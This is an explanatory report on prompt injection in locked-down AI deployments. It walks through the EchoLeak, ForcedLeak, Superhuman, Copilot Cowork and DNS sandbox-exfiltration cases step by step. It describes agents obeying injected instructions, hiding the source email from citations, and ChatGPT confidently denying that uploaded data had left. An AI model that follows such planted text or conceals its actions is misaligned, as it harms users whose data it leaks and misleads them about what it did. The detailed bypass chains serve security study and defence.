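# Prompt injection in restricted AI environments: how interfaces, integrations and tools leave routes open

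## What prompt injection is and what a locked-down environment restricts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those from the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the product). *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the company Preamble with finding the weakness and reporting it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it later that year after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own safety rules. Jailbreaking a chatbot mostly embarrasses its vendor, but prompt injection can make the chatbot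 act against its user.

Organisations often run these systems in a locked-down environment. Only employees can log in, code that the model writes runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach), and the system has little or no access to the internet. An outsider's text can still get in, because much of the model's work is reading what other people wrote. It is a different problem when an AI system exceeds its limits without any outsider's text being involved.

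### One email, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can only read, send and forward email. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), uses almost the same set-up as a hypothetical case. An employee asks for a summary of the inbox, which includes a message from an outsider. The message proposes a meeting at ten and then tells the assistant, in ordinary prose, to forward every email in the inbox to the sender.

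The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The context starts with the developer's instructions, a description of the three functions and the employee's request. The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured line that names the reading function and the email to fetch. An ordinary program reads that line, fetches the email, adds its full text to the context and runs the model again. The next output might be another read, the summary or a call to the forwarding function. If it is a forwarding call, the program carries it out with the employee's permissions, because the call looks the same whether the employee or the outsider wanted it. The program then adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats for the second and third emails.

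A model run in such a loop, choosing tools, reading their results and acting again, is an agent. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of agents under injection, write the loop in symbols that make the weak point easy to see. At step $t$ the context has four parts,

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{agent},t},\ C_{\text{env},t}),$$

which are the developer's rules, the user's request, the record of the agent's own messages and actions, and everything that has come back from the environment. A function $\Gamma$ turns the four parts into one input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model picks its next output from that input, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$. If the output is a tool call, a gate $\mathcal{P}(C_t, u_t)$ returns one of three verdicts: allow, hold for human review, or block. The outsider can write only to $C_{\text{env},t}$. But $\Pi$ takes in the whole of $x_t$,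 so the outsider's part can influence any call the agent makes afterwards. In a product without extra defences the gate is permissive, and little stands between the model's choice and its execution.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model directly, as when a customer tries to make a translation service do something else. The email above is a case of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's text sits in material that the model reads while working, and the attacker may never use the product. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that people had until then assumed the user was doing the prompting.

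An attacker can deliver a prompt injection by publishing a web page for a search to retrieve, emailing someone whose assistant reads their inbox, hiding text in an image, or leaving a snippet on a website for people to copy and paste into a chatbot. Each is an interaction path, meaning any route by which text reaches the model or the model's output has an effect outside it.

In one demonstration, researchers gave a mock assistant an inbox and an address book. An injected email made the model look up the user's contacts and send them the same email, which other assistants might then read. The mock application used only prepared content, so the test touched no real mailbox. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that could read the open page. Instructions on the page that were invisible to human readers steered the chatbot, including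 instructions of a kind that Bing's filter blocked when a user typed them. The researchers planted these instructions in local pages, not public ones. They named no victims and wrote that effective mitigations were lacking.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Everything in a language model's context "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", as Willison puts it, where tokens are words or fragments of words. Special markers in the sequence show where a system message, a user's turn or a tool's result begins and ends. The surrounding software inserts these markers, and someone who can only write the body of an email does not control them. How well they protect against prompt injection depends on how strongly they influence the way the model processes the text.

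Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role language models internally assign to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles, then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took user-written text from 200 real conversations and labelled it as tool output, which is roughly what happens when a model reads an injected email through a tool. The wording outweighed the label. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than 20% of being a tool's.

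Another of their experiments tied this to attacks. The researchers planted a command to send out a file in a web page that an agent had to summarise, framing the same command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifiers rated it least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group where they rated it most user-like. Changing the framing alters more than the apparent source, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause, but it persisted when the researchers controlled for the role each framing claimed. The models ranged from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the largest commercial models represent sources in the same way.

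Developers train models to give the labels more weight. Wallace and colleagues proposed a ranking that puts the developer's system message first, then the user, then tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction that was out of line with a higher one, and to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool output. This is stricter than the behaviour they describe as ideal, in which an agent looking for a basketball score should follow a website's instruction to click for the score. A model that never acted on low-ranked text would be safe from injection but, they conceded, much worse at following instructions.

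Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, made the ranking precise. Each rank in turn narrows the set of acceptable responses, and the model disregards an instruction if obeying it would leave no acceptable response at all. Read literally, this rule excludes contradictions and lets additions through. Summarising an inbox and forwarding it are compatible, so the employee in the example gets no protection until some higher-ranked instruction forbids obeying emails. (Wallace and colleagues had counted merely unrelated instructions among those to ignore.)

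During training, a second model attacked GPT-5-Mini and kept revising its attacks. The share of test prompts on which GPT-5-Mini followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Against human testers who adapted as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. OpenAI was testing its own model, partly on its own tests. The improvement is large, but the human testers still got through on nearly 12% of prompts, and an attacker can write another email if the first one fails.

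Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an earlier problem that software engineers have solved. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor can type SQL where the form expects a name and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text to the database separately, as the value for that placeholder. The database interprets the command without using the value, so nothing in the value can become a command.

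The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this remedy does not work for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, explains that databases already process commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. A developer can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data, but the model still bases its verdict on all the text, including the hidden line.

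David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. OpenAI has conceded something close to this. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company calls deterministic guarantees "challenging". David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can repair a language model in this respect. He therefore wants ordinary code, which does not depend on the model's judgement, to limit what the model can do. Some designs go further and split planning and reading into separate components, but they build the separation around the model.

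### What "locked down" usually means

In practice, "locked-down" means some mix of six restrictions. The table shows what each one inspects and what it would do about the outsider's email. In this example, the assistant reaches the mailbox through a connector, a link that lets a model read from or write to an outside service.

| Restriction | What it inspects | Effect on the email attack |
|---|---|---|
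| Login limits | Who opens a session, and with what permissions | None: the employee logs in, and the outsider has no need to |
| Sandbox | Which files, programs and networks the code inside tries to reach | None: forwarding runs through the mail connector, outside the sandbox |
| Network allowlist (a list of the only permitted destinations) | The address of each connection | None: the company's own mail service is on the list |
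| Content security policy (a rule sent with a web page) | The addresses from which the browser loads images and other content | None: forwarding an email loads nothing |
| Filter | The wording of text on its way in or out | Some: it stops phrasings it recognises |
| Approval prompt | The proposed action, as the user sees it on screen | Strong, if forwarding triggers a prompt and the employee reads it |

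None of these examines why the model acts. A login check confirms that the employee may use the mailbox, and every later action runs with that permission, whoever prompted it. In the EchoLeak attack, a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant exfiltrate files (move them to someone with no right to them). UT Austin lecture slides on sandboxing agents cite EchoLeak as proof that the threat is real.

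Allowlists and content security policies permit requests by address, but an approved address can host services its approver didn't consider. Willison's running collection of notes, *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, includes several such cases. In January 2026 he described a demonstration against Superhuman AI, an email product. Its content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, and a form there could record any data included in an image request. An injected email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages this way. Superhuman issued a fix, and Willison mentions no real victim.

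Two restrictions failed together in Google Antigravity, a programming tool, when the security company PromptArmor tested it in November 2025. The browser's default allowlist included a service on which anyone can log incoming requests. A separate rule stopped the model's file-reading tools from opening certain files that held credentials, but it did not cover the command line, which the model used to open one of those files when instructions on a web page told it to. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but Google listed data theft through injection in Antigravity among the known issues it was working to fix. Willison mentions no victim in his note.

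Filters inspect the text itself, but a malicious instruction may not look like one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and mentions a meeting the recipient supposedly attended. In testing, it worked half the time. OpenAI names no victim and gives no date for a fix for this email. It says that filters do not usually catch attacks of this quality, because detecting them requires judging whether a plausible business request is a lie, often without the necessary information. David C also objects to lists of banned phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

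An approval prompt comes closest to checking why an action is being taken, because the person who reads it knows what they requested. Rehberger showed with a ChatGPT plugin that a web page could get the model to steal a user's email, and the fix was a confirmation step before sending. He recommends that such prompts show the data involved as well as the action. However, they protect only against actions that trigger them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because mail to oneself seems harmless. Researchers showed that such a message could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened it. Willison reported neither a fix nor a victim in his May 2026 note.

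Checks on single actions also miss harm that builds up over several. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes attacks in which the agent has permission to take each step, but the steps together cause damage. For example, an agent permitted to read and send mail could be made to forward private messages to an attacker.

### What an attacker needs

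Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted text (any text that someone other than the user or operator could have written), and it can communicate outward. Even when all three are present, an attack may fail because the model may refuse. If one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data. An email connector meets all three conditions by itself, because a mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send messages from it.

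An outbound channel is anything the model can influence and an attacker can observe from outside, whether or not anyone built it to carry data. When an image loads, its server receives the request and the exact address requested. Clicking a link has the same effect. Greshake and colleagues designed an attack in which a chatbot persuades a user to give a name, then passes it on through the side effects of a web search. Willison considers this part of the trifecta usually the easiest to remove, and says vendors have fixed most reported cases by closing the particular channel. These fixes don't make the model any less vulnerable to injected instructions.

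Prompt injection can also cause harms other than theft, which need no outward channel, only untrusted text and an agent with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's terms "source" and "sink" cover both kinds of harm. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In his own demonstrations, Rehberger showed that a web page could cause a ChatGPT plugin to switch a user's private code repositories to public, and that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it. OpenAI removed the plugin, but his paper mentions no fix for the Copilot problem.

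Zhao and colleagues tested more serious actions on OpenClaw, an agent they ran on a real server with test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker's goals included transferring the money and changing security settings, as well as stealing data. Across 169 cases and five underlying models, the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal) ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. Attacks sent in messages from unverified members of a group chat succeeded every time.

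David C relays a rule for limiting such authority, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. The assistant in the first example would therefore lose its forwarding function when it opened the stranger's email. It could still write the summary, and the stranger's text could still distort it.

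## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an outsider's email reaches an assistant only employees can use

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In early 2025 it could search an employee's mail and files and write answers from them, but it could not send an email by itself, and only employees could open it. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, still found that an outsider could extract company data from it by sending one email. They named the attack EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

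EchoLeak was a demonstration. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the team behind it spent about three months working out how Copilot functions internally. Ravia (2025), the head of the team, then published the whole chain in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describing Microsoft's safeguards and how his colleagues got past each of them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), two researchers at George Washington University, later reconstructed the case from public material in *EchoLeak*, without repeating the attack. They add a timeline and an assessment of possible defences.

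Aim called EchoLeak a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background and follows the instructions it finds there. The technical accounts describe a narrower attack, in which the email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something else and Copilot fetches it as possibly useful material. So the employee has to ask Copilot a question, but doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

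### How the email gets into an unrelated answer

The email must first pass the company's mail security, which looks for spam, malware and dangerous attachments. Reddy and Gujral assume it gets through because it contains only text. Aim's attack also worked from any sender's address.

Once delivered, the email is one of the documents Copilot can draw on. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program looks for material relevant to the employee's question and adds it to the context before the model runs. The search covers the employee's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chats. A permission system controls this search and, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, gives each employee access only to their own data. But the system checks who may read a document, not who wrote it, so the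 outsider's email passes because employees may read their own mail.

The attacker does not know what the employee will ask, and an email about one subject will rarely match. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so Ravia reasons from a common design. In that design, a separate model (an embedding model) converts every passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The search program compares the vector of the question, $q$, with the vector of each passage, $d$, by the cosine of the angle between them,

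$$s(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert},$$

and gives the model the $k$ passages that score highest.

A short email has one vector, and it reaches the context only if a question happens to fall near it. A long one behaves differently, because the search program cuts long documents into passages and converts each of them separately. Suppose the attacker's email yields $m$ passages on different subjects. It then gets into the context whenever

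$$\max_{1 \le i \le m} s(q, d_i) > s_k(q),$$

where $s_k(q)$ is the $k$-th highest score among the employee's genuine passages. Every extra subject gives the left-hand side another chance to be large. The attacker repeats the same instructions in each passage, so it makes no difference which one the search finds.

Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and notes that many short emails would also work. Aim used one long email, formatted as a set of staff guides on topics such as onboarding, common HR questions and leave. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and the email would have more competition in a mailbox full of genuine HR documents.

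His team also considered a more systematic method. A language model can still understand a text after small random changes to its characters, but those changes can move the text's vector a long way. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. The same model rated two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, as more similar than that. An attacker could in principle spread altered copies across the whole range of likely questions. But to place them well, Aim would have needed to know which embedding model Copilot used, and the staff guides worked without that knowledge.

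### Why the injection filter let it through

Microsoft had placed a filter in front of the model to keep injections from reaching it. The filter was a set of classifiers, programs trained to recognise indirect prompt injection from the wording of incoming text. Microsoft calls such injections cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA).

Aim's researchers got past them by phrasing the email as advice to the employee who received it, without mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. The model followed the advice.

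Ravia partly attributes the failure to a shortage of training data, because an injection can take any subject, tone or language. More data would help only so far in this case, because business email consists largely of people giving each other instructions. A classifier strict enough to stop this message would also have stopped a lot of legitimate mail.

### From the answer to the attacker's server

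The model now had the attacker's instructions in its context, along with any company data retrieved for the employee's question. Its only output was an answer on the employee's screen, so the attacker needed an answer that would make another program contact the attacker's server. The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write it into a web address on that server.

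Microsoft's software was meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Copilot writes these answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. In Markdown, a link's address usually comes directly after the words to click on, but it can also go on its own line elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. The software missed links written the second way, so the link stayed in the answer.

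The employee still had to click a link, but an image needs no click because a browser fetches images as soon as it displays a page. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as its syntax for links and includes the same alternative notation. The software also missed images written in that notation.

The browser then refused to fetch the image. The content security policy on Copilot's page listed about thirty sources for images, most of them Microsoft's own, and the attacker's server was not one of them. The policy worked as Microsoft had designed it, but it only checked which server the browser contacted and could not control what that server did next.

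Aim's researchers searched the approved servers for one that would pass a request on to another address. The server had to make the new request itself, because a browser that expects an image will not run code from the server or, according to Ravia, follow a redirect to another address. They first found a candidate in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, which fetches outside content to display on a page. That route worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's own site. They then found a service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, that would fetch any address for anyone. In the finished attack, the browser contacted this Teams service, which the policy allowed, and the service then contacted the attacker's server with the company's data in the address.

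Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The attacker therefore wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. The safeguard depended on the same model that the attacker was steering. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

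The attack could take anything in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for it, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not extract a whole mailbox at once. But employees tend to ask Copilot about their current work, and each question adds the relevant files to the context.

### Scope violation and the confused deputy

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the outsider's email referred to the employee's documents and earlier messages, and the model acted on that reference even though the email should not have affected the use of any data outside itself.

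He argues that a narrow name makes a narrow defence possible, and compares the case with buffer overflows, an old family of programming errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had singled out the overflows that occur in one region of memory, the stack, they could put a marker value there and stop the program if the marker changed. Aim sells a product that it says detects scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category. Scope violations are also harder to identify than a changed marker, because a legitimate request can bring an outsider's text together with company data too, as when an employee asks Copilot to check a supplier's email against internal price lists. To tell such a request from an attack, a detector has to work out whose instruction the model was following, which nobody can yet do reliably.

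Ravia also likens the model to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. If such a program is carelessly written, a user without those privileges can get it to do things that require them. The general form of this problem is the confused deputy, which Norm Hardy described in a 1988 paper of that name.

Hardy's example came from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that turns what programmers write into something a machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics on its own use there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to save some optional output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to change that file,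 even though the customer didn't, and the billing records were lost.

Every check in this story worked correctly. The compiler was allowed to write in the directory, and it wrote where its user had told it to. But it used the company's authority to write to a file the customer had named, and nothing in the system connected that name with the customer's own, smaller authority. Hardy proposed combining the name and the authority in a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers would hand over a capability instead of a file name, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it and couldn't ask the compiler to write there.

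Copilot's position is much like the compiler's. It can read company files with the employee's permissions, and it takes instructions from a context that an outsider has helped to write. The Teams service is also a deputy, because the browser trusted it and it fetched whatever address it received. Hardy's remedy could work for the Teams service, which receives requests in a fixed format and could require proof that Microsoft had issued the address. The remedy is much harder to apply to the model, because the outsider's request is a few sentences among thousands and not a separate item that could carry a token.

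Reddy and Gujral suggest separating texts by origin before the model sees them. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only if the employee asked for it. EchoLeak would have failed, whatever the email contained, if Copilot had never used outside email to answer questions about internal projects. They concede that this makes Copilot less useful, since much of what an employee wants to know about a project may be in messages from customers and suppliers.

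Their assessment credits stricter content security policies with stopping the automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so this is a judgement, and it depends on what "stricter" means. They recommend approving only those of the company's own servers that the product needs, without wildcards. The Teams service was Microsoft's own, so such a policy would have blocked it only if someone had examined what the service does or noticed that Copilot didn't need it.

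### The fix and the two severity scores

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Gruss's account, reported by Goldman, Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further security issues around the flaw in May, and took five months in all, which Gruss considered very long. He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim held back its findings until the flaw was fixed. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June.

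Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly now strips the alternative link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and has added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. The first measure closes a particular gap, but only the second, which is optional, changes which texts can influence an answer.

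Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected any customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also cites Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim knew of no victims. These assurances depend mainly on Microsoft's word. An affected employee would have had little to report, but each theft would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so the company was in a good position to check.

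Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which is "high". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists both scores and the ratings behind them. Microsoft and the US database give the flaw the same subscore for ease of attack, 3.9, because they agree that an attacker could work over the internet without an account, special conditions or any action by the user. They also agree that the loss of confidentiality would be high.

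They part ways over the damage. Microsoft judged that the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component into things that component is not responsible for, and that it slightly affects the integrity of data as well as its secrecy. The US database accepted neither point. Its impact subscore is therefore 3.6 and Microsoft's is 4.7. The scoring standard adds the two subscores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the damage crosses such a boundary, and rounds up:

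$$3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5, \qquad 1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.288 \rightarrow 9.3.$$

So the gap comes entirely from a disagreement over boundaries, not over how easy the attack was. If Copilot and the mail and files it can read count as one system, nothing crossed a boundary, but Ravia assumes throughout that something did. In the same database entry, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 14 June 2025 lists no exploitation but rates the attack as one that criminals could automate.

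Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. It argued that earlier demonstrations either required the user to point a chatbot at a malicious document or could extract only very limited data. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, described it instead as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. These views are compatible, because EchoLeak took data out by a known route but was new in getting an unsolicited email into the answer to an unrelated question, then past four safeguards in a row.

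### The same outlet in other products

Gruss told Goldman in June 2025 that other platforms, including Salesforce's Agentforce, might have the same weakness. Companies use Agentforce to build AI agents that work with their customer records. Less than seven weeks later, on 28 July, the security vendor Noma reported such a flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce and called it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how it worked.

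Salesforce lets companies put an enquiry form on their public websites, and whatever a visitor types becomes a sales lead in the customer database. Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the new lead, the agent read the instructions as part of the record. It then collected information about other leads and put it into the address of an image. This attack is simpler than EchoLeak because the employee asks about the record the attacker wrote, so the attacker does not need to guess what the employee will ask about.

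Salesforce had a content security policy against this, but one of the domains it approved had expired. Noma bought the domain for about five dollars and received the data on its own server. The policy was presumably sound when Salesforce wrote it, but the browser could not detect that an approved domain had changed owners.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the policy. In September it also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, which should stop them from generating links or images that point anywhere else. The Hacker News names no affected customers but passes on advice to search existing leads for suspicious entries. Ravia said that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that more would follow.

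Superhuman's email assistant leaked data through Google Forms, whose domain had neither expired nor changed hands. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the injected email tricked the assistant with the pretext that it had to offer the user a feedback form on the quality of its search results. The form belonged to the attacker, and the browser submitted it by trying to load an image. Aim's attack had needed an approved server that would forward a request, but here the approved server stored the data itself.

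Superhuman's fix did not protect other products that trusted the same domain. On 21 April 2026 PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy, reported that data could also be taken out through Google Forms in OpenAI's agent Codex. According to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, the form received legal correspondence and financial plans in a demonstration where a user asked Codex to sort incoming email, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Lists of approved destinations for code sandboxes have the same weakness.

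Microsoft met the problem again in May 2026, this time through images in messages that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user. Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it would ask before sending an email or posting a Teams message, but it did not ask when the message was to its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that users could not turn off this exception. The images loaded in Teams or Outlook rather than in Cowork, so checks on Cowork's own chat page would not have caught them.

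Cowork could also leak more data with each image request than Copilot did in 2025. It can obtain download links that anyone can use without logging in. An attacker who receives one of these links in an image request can download the whole file.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the malicious instructions took up five of the 81 lines in a skill, a file of directions that a user uploads to teach the agent a task. The user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork applied the skill, and the attack was completed in all five trials. At first, Cowork chose automatically between two of Anthropic's models. When PromptArmor selected the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, the same text worked again and exposed more files, because the model searched more thoroughly for recent documents. Five trials is a small sample, and the user first had to upload a poisoned file, which requires much more of the user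 than receiving an email. PromptArmor says that other sources of untrusted text would also work. It also warns about scheduled tasks, where Cowork would repeat the review every week with nobody watching.

PromptArmor published this as a design risk rather than a bug, and describes no fix and no real victim. It reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox in June 2026, which Microsoft had mitigated by 19 August, according to *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass*. Administrators can disable the links by blocking downloads of sensitive files, but employees can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

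## ChatGPT and Claude code sandboxes: data leaves without open internet access

EchoLeak depended on the employee's browser, which fetched an image from an address containing company data. An assistant that can run code gives an attacker another way to send data out, because a program can use the network without a browser. ChatGPT and Claude write and run short programs for tasks such as calculating exact statistics from an uploaded spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, and vendors usually block its internet access or limit it to an allowlist.

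Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers at four security companies got data out of sandboxes without open internet access. They sent it through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses; through a service that many sandboxes shared; and to a destination that the vendor had approved. These were demonstrations, and the companies name no real victims. All four have a commercial interest in security: Check Point sells network security products, BeyondTrust sells controls over privileged accounts, Oasis Security sells a platform for managing the accounts that software uses, and PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products.

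### Name lookup as a way out

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated Linux environment. OpenAI said the container could not make direct outbound network requests, and Check Point's researchers confirmed that ordinary attempts to reach an outside server failed. However, the container could still look up domain names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the researchers used these lookups to send data out of the container and commands into it.

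Computers find each other by numerical address, so a program that has only a server's name must first look up its address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that handles such queries for many computers. If the resolver does not have the address stored, it finds the server responsible for that domain and sends the query there. The owner of the domain controls that server and can see the full name in each query.

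An attacker can therefore register a domain and have code in the sandbox look up a name under it that contains a piece of stolen text. The resolver, which can reach the internet, passes the name to the attacker's server. The sandbox itself never connects to that server, so a rule against outside connections doesn't stop the leak.

The attacker's server can also send data into the sandbox by including a fragment of a message in its answer to each query, which code in the sandbox then reads. Check Point's researchers used this return path to run commands in the container and receive the results. The commands bypassed the model, so nothing appeared in the conversation and the model's safety checks did not apply.

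But the attacker's instructions first had to get into the victim's conversation. The researchers suggested that an attacker could publish them as a prompt for people to copy, perhaps one that promised to unlock paid features for free. Someone who expected a trick like that might not be surprised by long blocks of strange text. After the user pasted the prompt, every later message could leak.

The attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that an outside developer has configured for other people to use. Developers are not supposed to see what users tell their GPTs. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received a medical assessment. The researchers' server also received the assessment, along with the patient's name.

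Custom GPTs can send data to outside services through a feature called Actions. ChatGPT then shows the user the destination and the data, and waits for approval. The name lookup did not use Actions, so the user saw no approval request. Check Point adds that the model assumed the container could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as an external transfer to refuse or raise with the user. This is an inference from the model's behaviour, but it fits ChatGPT's confident denial when the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere.

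When Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem internally. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published.

### The same weakness at Amazon

BeyondTrust (2026) found a similar gap in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run their own agents. AgentCore's tool for running code had a network setting called Sandbox, which Amazon advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". In their first test, the researchers ran a command with this setting on that tried to contact a monitoring server. The command failed to connect, but the server still received the name lookup.

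Amazon asked for a fuller demonstration, so BeyondTrust built one using a spreadsheet file with instructions planted among its data. An agent may read such a file into its context before it writes the analysis program. If it treats the planted instructions as part of its task, it writes a program that fetches the attacker's commands and returns the results, using name lookups for both. BeyondTrust doesn't report how often this step succeeds, which depends on the model and on how the customer has built the agent.

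The permissions that a customer gives the sandbox determine whether an attacker can reach one spreadsheet or most of a company's data. A default set in Amazon's starter toolkit allowed the sandbox to read every file store in the customer's account and gave it full access to databases and stored passwords. BeyondTrust, which has a commercial interest in warning about excessive permissions, demonstrated the attack by taking made-up customer records, access keys and revenue figures from a file store.

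BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of the product, and it gave the researcher a $100 gift card. It also rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. Amazon said publicly that sandboxes needed name lookup to use its file storage, and that customers could get complete isolation by choosing a more elaborate network setting. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Amazon closed the route on 15 April.

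### A package repository as a shared mailbox

Check Point Research examined ChatGPT's containers again in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a report by Alexey Bukhteyev that its *AI Research* page lists under 8 September 2026. This time, data passed from one ChatGPT account to another through a service inside OpenAI's network.

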